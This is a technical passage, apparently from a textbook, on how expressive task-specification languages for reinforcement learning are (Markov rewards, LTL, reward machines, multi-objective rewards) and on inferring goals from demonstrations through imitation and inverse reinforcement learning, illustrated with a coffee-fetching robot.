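Discounts and deadlines change the meaning of the task. The lack of a PAC guarantee comes instead from judging behavior over an infinite future in an unknown environment, and it affects the formula as much as the limit-average reward that replaces it.

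If Alice only needs the car to avoid a second visit during a ten-hour trip, she can set a deadline without giving up anything, and she gets a guarantee. If she means that the car must never make a second visit, she has to know something about the transition probabilities or use a policy whose quality she cannot certify.

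## How the formal specification languages compare

LTL can express some tasks that no Markov reward can, but that doesn't mean it can express everything a reward can. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 specification languages with one another. They say one language covers another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. The policies are stationary but may randomise, and the reward machines use discounting.

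The test is stricter than requiring an optimality-preserving translation, because the whole order of policies has to match, not just the best ones. It is more lenient in another way. Alice may write a new specification for each environment after studying its transition probabilities, so if a language fails the test, learning more about the office would not help her.

### Rankings that separate the languages

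In the earlier example, a robot stands beside a vase and knocks it over with a fixed probability α at each step. Alice ranks α = 0 first and all other values equal last, because the vase eventually breaks whenever α is above 0. The table uses a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact.

| α | Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | Limit average | Probability that the vase never breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
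| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The limit average and the LTL formula both produce Alice's ranking. No discounted reward can, because discounted value varies continuously with the policy. If all the policies with α above 0 had the same value, the policy with α = 0 would have that value too. Reward machines fail for the same reason, since rewards after some step are worth almost nothing and a tiny α hardly affects what happens before that step.

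LTL has a different weakness, which is that it cannot express some rankings of policies that rewards can. Suppose a drinks machine has buttons for coffee, tea and water, and Alice ranks a robot that always presses coffee first, one that always presses tea second, and one that always presses water third. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three buttons produce this order, with or without discounting. But nothing here is random, so each policy produces a single run, and an LTL formula gives it a score of 1 if the formula is true of that run and 0 if it is false. At least two of the three policies must therefore get the same score.

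The limit average does not depend on the rewards in any finite beginning of a run. Suppose the robot can reach the office through the garden or the basement, in two moves either way, and then stays there forever. If Alice prefers the garden, she can give a discounted reward of 1 for entering it, or use the formula F "garden". Under a limit average, both routes have the same value, which is the reward per step for staying in the office.

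Another of the 17 languages computes the expected discounted return of a Markov reward and then applies any function Alice chooses. It can express "coffee in one room and tea in the other", which no Markov reward can. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in either room. At each step, it gets 1 for coffee in the first room or tea in the second, and −1 for the opposite choices. With γ = 0.9, the two acceptable policies have expected returns of 10 and −10, and the policies that choose the same drink in both rooms have 0. Taking the absolute value gives both acceptable policies 10 and leaves the other two at 0.

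This language cannot express "eventually coffee, eventually tea and eventually water" at the three-button machine. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three drinks, a robot that always presses tea and a robot that presses each button a third of the time both have an expected return of 10. Any function of the expected return therefore gives them the same score, even though the first robot never satisfies the formula and the second satisfies it with probability 1. Other rewards lead to similar problems.

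### At least 50% likely, and no more is better

Now let the robot make a single choice between coffee and tea. Alice wants the probability of coffee to be at least 50%, and a higher probability is no better. Suppose she tries to express this by giving each run a score, u(coffee) or u(tea). A policy that chooses coffee with probability p then has an expected score of

p · u(coffee) + (1 − p) · u(tea).

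She ranks p = 1 above p = 0, so u(coffee) must be higher than u(tea). But she ranks p = 1 and p = 0.5 equally, so u(coffee) must equal the average of u(coffee) and u(tea). That is possible only if the two scores are the same.

This rules out Markov rewards, reward machines, limit averages and LTL, because each amounts to giving every run a number and taking the expected value. Applying a function to that expected value works, since Alice can reward coffee with 1 and tea with 0, then score a policy 1 if its expected reward is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

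| Ranking | Markov reward | Reward machine | Limit average | LTL | Function of expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase never breaks, all other policies equal | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always coffee, then always tea, then always water | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Garden above basement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different drinks in the two rooms | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
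| Each of three drinks at least once | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coffee at least 50% likely | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities, such as a bonus for randomness. Entropy, a common measure of randomness, is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. With this bonus, Alice can rank tossing a coin for the last cup above giving it directly to Ana or to Ben, which is impossible with any score on single runs. Subramani and colleagues conclude that regularised rewards, functions of the expected return, reward machines, LTL and limit averages can each express something that the other four cannot.

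Some of the positive results depend on considering only stationary policies. For these policies, an ordering of occupancy measures can reproduce any ranking that a reward machine produces. This is no longer true when policies may have memory. A robot that strictly alternates between coffee and tea has the same occupancy measure as one that chooses at random in the right proportions, but a reward machine can reward the two differently. The negative results still hold for policies with memory.

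### Several objectives and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for some common families of task. In one family, Alice has several rewards and ranks policies by some rule that uses only their expected totals. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The argument has three steps:

1. Two policies with the same expected total on every objective must rank equally, so the single reward must give them equal value.
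2. All these values are linear in the occupancy measure.
3. If a linear function can change only when at least one of several other linear functions changes, it is a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant.

Suppose Alice judges a policy by the average number of cups that Ana or Ben gets, whichever is lower. Serving only Ana gives her 10 cups and Ben none, serving only Ben does the reverse, and tossing a coin each morning gives each of them 5 on average. Alice ranks the coin toss first. Any weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's cups gives the coin toss the average of the other two policies' values, so the coin toss can't beat both. The same theorem shows that a reward can't express lexicographic rankings or limits on expected values either, except in trivial cases. For instance, if Ben gets at least as many cups as Ana whatever the robot does, Alice's rule reduces to counting Ana's cups.

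Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem does not imply theirs, because an environment can have infinitely many runs and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

Risk-averse objectives are a second family. Suppose Alice prefers 5 cups for certain to an even chance of 11 or none, although the gamble yields 5.5 on average. She could value each outcome by the square root of the number of cups, which gives 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble. In a single decision, she can use those square roots as the rewards. Over a run, the rewards are added together, which leaves almost no freedom in how she can value the total number of cups.

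To see why, let γ = 0.5, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for producing no cup, one cup or two cups in a step. Producing two cups in the first step and none afterwards gives a return of 2. Producing one cup at every step gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A new reward that ranks runs in the same order must also give these two runs equal returns. If it keeps 0 for no cup and 1 for one cup, it must give 2 for two cups, not √2. Skalse and Abate prove that for any γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Markov rewards therefore cannot express the usual risk-averse utilities.

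The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In an environment where each run has only one rewarded step, a square root causes no difficulty. State augmentation also removes the obstacle for tasks that end. If the state records the number of cups so far, the robot can receive the increase in the square root at each step, without discounting.

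### Several rewards with limits

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when a set of rewards, each with a lower limit on its expected total, can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Each limit is a linear constraint on a policy's occupancy measure. Miura shows that such a set exists exactly when no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of those of acceptable policies.

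In the two-room task with γ = 0.9, Alice can use two rewards. One gives 1 for each press of the tea button, with a lower limit of 2, and the other gives −1, with a lower limit of −8. Together they require the discounted number of presses to lie between 2 and 8. This number is 4.74 or 5.26 for the two acceptable policies, 0 for coffee in both rooms, and 10 for tea in both. A single reward with one limit cannot separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, because the two pairs have the same average occupancy measure.

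Miura also proves that suitable limits always exist if every listed policy is deterministic and no unacceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an acceptable one. This is because deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points. This guarantee does not cover randomized policies. A robot that tosses a coin before every press has the average occupancy measure of the two acceptable policies, so any limits that allow those two also allow the coin-tossing robot, even if it serves coffee in both rooms half an hour before a tea party.

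### The dispute over scalar reward

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They acknowledge that an agent may have several objectives, but note that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They also prefer a general method to a separate one for each special case. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reply in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that methods for any number of objectives are more general, and that a single reward is the special case.

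Their main technical objection is that there may be no choice of weights that leads to the best compromise. Suppose the robot can also take a detour each day and serve 4 cups to each colleague.

| Policy | Cups for Ana and Ben on a given day | Average of the day's lower number | Lower of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only Ana | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve only Ben | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
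| Toss a coin each morning | 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Take the detour | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the detour is worth 4, while serving whichever colleague has the larger weight is worth at least 5, so no weights make the detour optimal. But the detour is the best policy if Alice wants both colleagues to get coffee every day. If she only cares about their averages over many days, the coin toss is best.

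Vamplew and colleagues call these two aims the expected scalarised return, which combines the objectives within each run and then averages across runs, and the scalarised expected return, which averages each objective across runs and then combines the averages. If the designer combines the objectives before the agent receives any reward, the agent can pursue only the expected scalarised return.

With a single reward function, the robot would get nothing until the end of the day and then a reward equal to the lower of the two cup counts, and its state would have to include both counts. Vamplew and colleagues argue that such rare rewards make learning slow, and that an agent which has the counts might as well use them directly. An agent that learns each total separately can also adapt quickly if Alice changes how she trades them off. However, this approach needs more computation, and its algorithms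 are less mature.

For tasks that end, Silver and colleagues are partly right. Any ranking based on a score for each run reduces to a scalar reward if the state includes enough memory of the run, though the robot may learn slowly. Even with memory, a scalar reward cannot express the lower of the two averages. Whatever score Alice gives each day, the coin toss gets the average of the scores for serving only Ana and serving only Ben, so it cannot beat both.

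The two groups also draw different lessons from the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. Silver and colleagues suggest that it might come to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues see a danger in an agent that has such abilities and no other objectives to weigh against collecting pebbles. That is a reason to include other objectives, but it doesn't by itself show that a single reward number is insufficient, because a weighted sum can combine several objectives into one number.

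### What the robot could do

The third family in Skalse and Abate's paper is modal tasks, which are instructions about what the robot could do, such as always being able to return to the start. Another of their examples is never entering a state from which the robot could quickly reach an unsafe one. Alice might want this for a robot trained in simulation, since the simulator may underestimate the risk of an accident.

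Skalse and Abate sketch a way to turn this into a reward. It uses an imaginary second robot that gets a reward of 1 for breaking the vase, after which its run ends, and has a discount factor of 0.7. If nothing is random, the second robot's best possible return is 1 when it is one move from breaking the vase, 0.7 from two moves away and 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04 from ten. At each step, Alice calculates this return for the state the real robot has just entered and subtracts it from the real robot's reward. Two robots that never touch the vase can now score differently because one of them stays closer to it.

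Alice cannot write this penalty in advance for every office, but the robot could learn it. While collecting experience for its own task, it would also estimate how well the imaginary robot could do from each state, without ever behaving like that imaginary robot. Skalse and Abate expect standard learning methods to converge in small environments, but they leave the proof and experiments to later work.

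Subramani and colleagues compare languages one environment at a time, so none of this would count as a gain over Markov rewards in their test.

### Saying more and computing less

A more expressive language is not always better to use. A rule that assigns a number to each infinite run can express every task that Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit averages can, but it may be impossible to write down, let alone optimise.

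Subramani and colleagues prove that a function applied to the return of each run, before averaging, is just as expressive. Their proof depends on giving each run its own return. With two buttons, rewards of 1 and 2 and γ = 0.1, pressing the buttons in the order 1, 2, 2, 1 gives a return that begins 1.221. The digits of the return record the entire run, so a function of the return can score runs in any way. But a standard computer number holds only about 16 digits, so in practice runs that first differ at the twentieth step get the same score. Another of their equivalences needs a separate reward for every possible transition. Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard the languages are to optimise, though they suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable in general.

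Abel and Ho treat this as a difference between semantics and syntax. A goal's semantics is the set of preferences it stands for, and its syntax is the form it's written in and the rules for combining its parts. Two goals can have nearly the same meaning but differ in how easy they are to plan with. In Abel and Ho's example, "cook at home more" is easier to plan with than "eat out less" because it's easier to start by choosing a dish than by listing restaurants to avoid.

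Abel and Ho classify goal languages by which preferences they can express and how they help an agent plan or learn. Markov rewards support dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the distribution of possible returns rather than only their average, expresses the same preferences as Markov rewards but can help an agent generalise. Lexicographic rewards express more than Markov rewards, but Abel and Ho list them as not supporting dynamic programming.

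Their classification ranks average reward above Markov reward on a single scale of expressive power. The choice between the garden and the basement shows why a single scale is not enough. Average reward can express some rankings that Markov reward can't, but it also loses some that Markov reward can express, so a designer who switches to it has to check which rankings she loses.

### Are inexpressible tasks irrational?

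One reply to all these results is that a reasonable person would not want the tasks that rewards cannot express. Subramani and colleagues consider this reply using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem applies if an environment has finitely many possible runs and Alice judges policies by the lotteries over runs that they produce. If her ranking of policies is complete and transitive but no score on single runs can express it, the ranking must violate independence or continuity. They ask whether languages that go beyond such scores would then add much.

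The reply applies to fewer tasks than it may seem to. Protecting the vase forever, valuing cups by their square root and serving different drinks in the two rooms all come from scoring single runs, so they satisfy both axioms, and Alice is not unreasonable to want any of them. No discounted Markov reward expresses them, either because of the discounting or because the state records too little.

The reply is stronger against the 50% task. Alice prefers coffee to tea. If she mixes each of them equally with coffee, independence requires her to prefer certain coffee to an even chance of coffee or tea, but she is indifferent. It is fair to ask her why a higher chance of coffee stops being better at exactly 50%. Perhaps she has another objective, such as saving beans. She should then state that objective too, which gives her either a trade-off that a reward can express or a constrained task. But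 if 50% is a rule someone else imposed on her, the robot still has to follow it, whether or not the rule satisfies the axioms.

Whether a preference counts as irrational also depends on what counts as an outcome. Miura suggests that sets of acceptable policies like the one in the two-room task violate independence. They do if the outcomes are occupancy measures, because an equal mixture of the two acceptable policies then looks identical to an equal mixture of the two unacceptable ones. If the outcomes are whole runs, the mixtures differ, because the robot always serves both drinks in one and never does in the other. Alice's preference between them then doesn't violate independence.

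## Demonstrations

An assistant fetches coffee twenty times, and Alice gives the robot the recordings. They contain squares and moves, but no statement of what made the runs good. The robot can treat them as:

- a policy to copy: in each state, do what the assistant did there
- an occupancy measure to match: make each transition as often as he did
- evidence of a hidden reward: work out what he was maximising, then maximise it
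- evidence of a hidden constraint or automaton: work out which rules or stages he was following, then follow them.

Copying a demonstrator's moves and inferring a reward from them can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. If someone moves the coffee machine, a robot that copies the demonstrator walks to the old spot, while a robot that has inferred a reward for getting coffee looks for the machine in its new place. A robot that infers a reward can still go to the old spot if it wrongly infers a reward for standing on that particular square.

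### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning uses recorded states and actions to train a policy to predict the assistant's action from the state. It needs no reward and no further contact with the office. But the robot's predictions affect which states it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this breaks the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

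Suppose the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of the assistant's usual route, and a mistake takes the robot somewhere he never went, where it stays lost. In a 100-step errand, the robot spends 4.9 steps lost on average. In a 200-step errand, it spends 18.8, nearly four times as many. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, in general, the loss of reward is at most roughly R × H × (error per step), where H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows with the square of H.

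In the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, the demonstrator says what he would have done in the states it reached, and the learner trains on his answers. If the robot learns to recover from each mistake in about two steps, it loses only about 0.2 steps in the shorter errand and 0.4 in the longer one.

Foster and colleagues show that plain cloning can do better than the old bound suggests. They train the policy to give the recorded actions a high probability (the logarithmic loss) and bound the probability that a whole run departs from the demonstrator's. If that probability is 1%, the robot loses at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, however long the run. For a deterministic demonstrator who follows the same rule at every step, the loss grows at most in proportion to the run's length, H. In the worst case, asking for corrections does not improve this bound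 without further assumptions about the policies.

These results suit discrete choices, such as moves on a grid, but a robot arm chooses continuous forces and angles, where small numerical errors are unavoidable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in this setting a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with H, even if disturbances to the system die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that an imitator cannot distinguish using the recordings. The corrections demonstrated on each system stabilise it but would destabilise the other, so an imitator that copies them may apply them to the wrong system.

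Committing to several actions at a time can avoid the problem. Generating actions with a diffusion model, which can represent more complicated randomness, can also avoid it. Plain cloning works too if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. If disturbances can grow on their own, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

A robot that only copies demonstrations cannot exploit flaws in a reward function, but it also lacks a ranking of which mistakes are worse. Penalising every departure from the demonstrations equally does not provide a useful ranking.

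### Matching the occupancy measure

A robot that matches the assistant's occupancy measure gets the same value as he does under every Markov reward, because value is linear in the occupancy measure. Alice therefore does not need to know which reward he had in mind.

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) notes that in a single environment, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy. Matching and copying therefore lead to the same behaviour given unlimited data from a stationary demonstrator. With twenty recordings, most squares have an observed occupancy of 0. Ho and Ermon point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) that exact matching would then require the robot to avoid all of those squares, just because the data are limited.

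They relax the requirement and connect it to reward. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates their result: inferring a reward from the assistant and then optimising it, with a bonus for randomness, produces the policy π that minimises

ψ*(ν_π − ν_E) − H(π).

Here ν_π and ν_E are the occupancy measures of the robot and the assistant, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The function ψ* measures the mismatch, and its form depends on which rewards the inference penalises. In Ho and Ermon's version, a classifier learns to distinguish the robot's transitions from the assistant's, while the robot learns to make them indistinguishable. The robot's reward comes from the classifier and keeps changing, as in the other convex objectives Zahavy and colleagues studied.

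### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same for every action available there and cancels from the comparison. As Oh derives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy's action a₁ is then optimal in state s exactly when

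Σ P(s′|s, a₁)V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) for every action a,

where the sums run over next states s′ and V is the value of following the policy. Since V is linear in the reward, these are linear inequalities. Any positive multiple of a reward that fits also fits, and so does the sum of two such rewards.

A three-cell corridor shows how much this leaves open. The coffee machine is in cell 3. The assistant can move left or right, and he stays where he is if he walks into an end wall. He always goes right. The goal reward gives 1 for every step that ends in cell 3, so with γ = 0.9 the three cells have values 9, 10 and 10. The shaped reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the goal reward, where the potential Φ(s) is the value of cell s.

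| Cell and action | Zero reward | Goal reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left (stays in 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1, right (to 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, left (to 1) | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 2, right (to 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, left (to 2) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3, right (stays in 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Always going right is optimal under all three rewards. The shaped reward gives nothing for reaching the machine, and someone who saw only that column might conclude that the assistant dislikes going left.

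Researchers have tried several ways of choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. According to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), Ng and Russell proposed the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, which gives no margin, but it works badly if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes.

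Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as cups delivered and decorations broken. If the assistant averages five cups and no breakages, a robot with the same averages earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. The robot can therefore imitate him without finding the weights, but only in the chosen features. If noise is not one of them, the robot may match his averages while moving noisily down the corridor.

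Many policies can match the same averages. Maximum causal entropy, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, picks the most random of them. The result is a policy that chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, including a bonus for future randomness. To fit the weights, the algorithm computes this policy, compares its average features with the assistant's, and raises the weight of any feature he collects more of. It repeats this until the averages agree. Rawat and Rust show that economists use nearly the same model for a different reason. They assume that the person is choosing optimally, but that each option also has a random advantage or drawback that observers cannot see.

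A noisy demonstrator reveals more about their preferences than a perfect one. In this model, someone who presses the coffee button 73% of the time and the tea button 27% of the time values coffee 1 unit more than tea, and someone who presses coffee 88% of the time values it 2 units more. A perfect demonstrator would press coffee every time in both cases.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new office

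*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* identifies what each kind of demonstrator leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. An optimal demonstrator leaves open every change to the reward that preserves the optimal actions. A noisy, maximum-entropy demonstrator leaves open only potential shaping and what the paper calls S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Neither affects the order of policies in the office where the assistant made the recordings, so Alice can ignore both.

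In a different office, the effect of shaping depends on how she stores the reward. Suppose the corridor's controls are reversed, so that "right" moves the robot left. If she stores the shaped column as a reward for moves between cells, whatever the action, the robot still goes to the machine, because potential shaping on transitions preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. If she stores it as a reward for each cell and action, "right" still earns 0 and "left" is still penalised, so the robot presses "right" and ends up in cell 1. Rawat and Rust make the same point about shaped rewards on states and actions, which contain the average potential of the next state under the old transition probabilities.

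S′-redistribution is a problem even when the reward is stored by transition. Suppose again that a door opens half the time and the average reward per push is 1. If x is the reward when it opens and y the reward when it stays shut, we can learn only that 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 from the recordings. In an office where the door opens nine times in ten, the average reward is 0.9x + 0.1y, which could still be any number. For example, it is −100 if x = −125.25 and y = 127.25.

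The paper proves this in general. If an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, then for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the first environment perfectly and gives the action that average in the second. Even a small difference is enough, but the rewards may have to be extreme. If the second door opens 51% of the time, an average of −100 requires x = −5,049. If Alice knows that all rewards lie between −2 and 2, the average can only be between 0.98 and 1.02. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but mild assumptions about their size can make small changes in the environment harmless.

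*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that potential shaping can also change the optimal policy when the discount factor changes. Suppose the goal reward in the corridor is shaped using γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100 on cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. Starting from cell 1, going to the machine is worth −91 and staying is worth −100, so the robot goes. If Alice then trains it with γ = 0.8, going is worth −96 and staying is worth −50, so it stays.

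A second environment can supply the missing information. If Alice also learns that pushing the other door has an average reward of 1.8, the two equations give x = 2 and y = 0. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potential shaping to very general state and action spaces. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a maximum-entropy policy, and uses a preference for sparse or low-rank rewards to choose among them. Sparseness does not single out one reward in the corridor example, because the goal reward has two nonzero entries, and so does a shaped version that gives 10 for entering cell 3 and −10 for leaving it.

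In games, the demonstrator's best action also depends on what the other players do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims only for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, but finds that demonstrations from one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

The method can be useful despite this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%. The ambiguity matters much less for recommending routes on familiar roads than for using the inferred reward in an environment with different transitions.

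### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far, the inference has used a correct model of how the assistant's reward leads to his actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also examines how wrong that model can be. If the model assumes perfect optimality, no error is tolerable. Boltzmann rationality, a noisy model in which the demonstrator chooses actions with higher optimal values more often, tolerates more error. Inference with this model recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes.

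Recovering the whole order of policies is harder, because the model must be right about everything except how noisy the demonstrator is. Suppose the demonstrator presses the button for coffee 80% of the time, water 15% and tea 5%, but actually likes tea more than water and presses water out of habit. The robot correctly learns that coffee is best, but it also ranks water above tea, so it serves water when the coffee runs out.

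A different problem arises when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. Someone who chooses coffee over tea 50.1% of the time slightly prefers coffee. A measurement error of 0.2 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference, and a robot that optimises the inferred reward then serves tea every time. So no continuous model guarantees that a small error in the observed policy leads to a small error in the normalised reward. The paper suggests excluding rewards close to zero, which would remove these cases.

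### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that anyone knows how the demonstrator plans. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns rewards into policies. The pair fits if p(R) is the policy they observe. At least four pairs fit the assistant in the corridor:

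| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | Positive for coffee |
| Chooses the worst plan | Negative for coffee |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the assistant does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what the assistant does, whatever the reward | 0 |

Every reward fits the person's behavior when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore its reward and produce that behavior anyway. Recording him in more offices cannot help, since different pairs of planner and reward can predict the same behavior everywhere. However, the pairs imply different things about what a robot should do to help him. If Alice cannot rule out any reward, then whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

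The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argue in two steps:

1. Any program for a planner and reward also yields the policy, by applying one to the other. The last two pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few lines, so coffee-lovers who plan well are about as simple as coffee-haters who plan badly.
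2. A reasonable pair is longer, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The second step is a disputable conjecture. If the behaviour actually arises from a complicated pair, that pair could still be the shortest way to produce it. The last two pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they are built from the policy. The argument also resembles a bad argument, which few people accept, that simplicity is no guide to physical laws because a bare list of events is a degenerate "theory" of the world.

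This objection weakens the case for the degenerate pairs, but does not address reversed signs. The original and sign-reversed versions predict the assistant's behaviour equally well and are almost equally simple. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore the difference, but it matters to Alice because it determines whether the robot brings coffee or hides it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but learning required an approximate planner, whose errors outweighed the gain. They conclude that some knowledge of human biases has to be built in.

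Armstrong and Mindermann also recommend adding assumptions, which they call normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong. In an example from Rawat and Rust, researchers made the easily accepted assumption that professional tennis players' reward is winning, which let them infer what the players believed about their serves.

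If Alice knows the assistant's biases, they can even help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever he wants, while an optimist mistakenly takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, and so reveals which reward he prefers.

### Demonstrators whom no Markov reward fits

Some demonstrators are competent, but no Markov reward on the recorded states explains their behaviour. One example is the errand with the coffee machine in a dead end, which requires memory. In every recording, the assistant leaves the starting square twice, first to the left for coffee and then downwards. A robot that clones him using position alone learns to choose each direction with probability 0.5 at that square. Half the time it goes down first and arrives without coffee, although all twenty demonstrations succeeded. Matching occupancy measures also discards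 information about the past, as with the robot that alternates coffee and tea.

A Markov reward also fails to explain an assistant who serves half of all visitors because he may use only 0.5 pods per visitor on average. The maximum-entropy model can reproduce his behaviour by assigning equal rewards to serving and declining, but this represents his limit as indifference. When one visitor in five brings a pod, he should serve 62.5% of visitors, while a robot with those equal rewards still serves 50%.

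Economists often explain random behaviour differently, by assuming that the person sees something the observer does not, as Rawat and Rust describe. Perhaps the assistant looks in the stockroom and serves whenever it is more than half full. He is then following a deterministic policy on a larger state, and Alice needs better recordings rather than a different kind of specification.

### Learning constraints and automata

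A detour can be evidence of a hidden constraint. Suppose Alice already knows that the assistant wants to deliver coffee quickly. The direct route takes four moves and has a return of 0.729, but in all twenty recordings he takes a six-move route with a return of 0.59. If he were a noisy planner with values multiplied by 10 in the formula above, he would take the longer route about 20% of the time, and the probability of taking it all twenty times would be about 10⁻¹⁴. A rule against entering some square on the direct route explains his choices much better.

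The recordings do not show which square the rule covers. If the detour avoids two squares, the rule could cover either or both. The recordings also do not show whether the assistant is obeying a ban, avoiding a large penalty, or following a habit. Blocking the detour would separate a ban from a penalty, because the assistant would go without coffee under a ban but might take the direct route under a penalty.

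If the task has stages, the robot can try to infer an automaton. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in any order while avoiding coral. A labelling function turns each recorded mission into a sequence of events. The algorithm gradually merges histories that seem to have similar continuations to produce an automaton with a probability on each transition. These probabilities serve as a measure of how the demonstrator prefers to do the task.

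Merging lets the automaton generalise by accepting sequences that nobody recorded, but some of them might be dangerous. Watanabe and colleagues therefore enforce safety rules throughout learning. In their experiments, the learned automaton never allowed unsafe behaviour, and the robot always completed the task. However, someone has to supply the safety rules and the labels.

Alice can reuse the automaton in another part of the sea by supplying a new labelling function, as she could with a reward machine. The planner also treats the fish as an opponent, so the robot can complete the task wherever the fish swim.

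*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to learn a reward machine without rewards, labels or machine states. It establishes which recordings of states, together with information about the policy, are enough to do this. In the active version, the learner requests extensions of particular recordings. In the coffee errand, if the assistant goes left from the starting square on one visit and down on the next, that is evidence that the machine needs at least two states.

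Memory does not remove the ambiguity about what the demonstrator requires. Suppose twenty recorded missions all visit the fish before the shipwreck. If the pilot had tossed a coin for each mission, the chance that all twenty would agree is about 1 in 500,000, so the order is almost certainly deliberate. But the pilot may require that order or merely prefer it, and more recordings of the same kind would not show which. Alice can find out by asking the pilot or by making the usual order impossible.

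## Instructions in natural language

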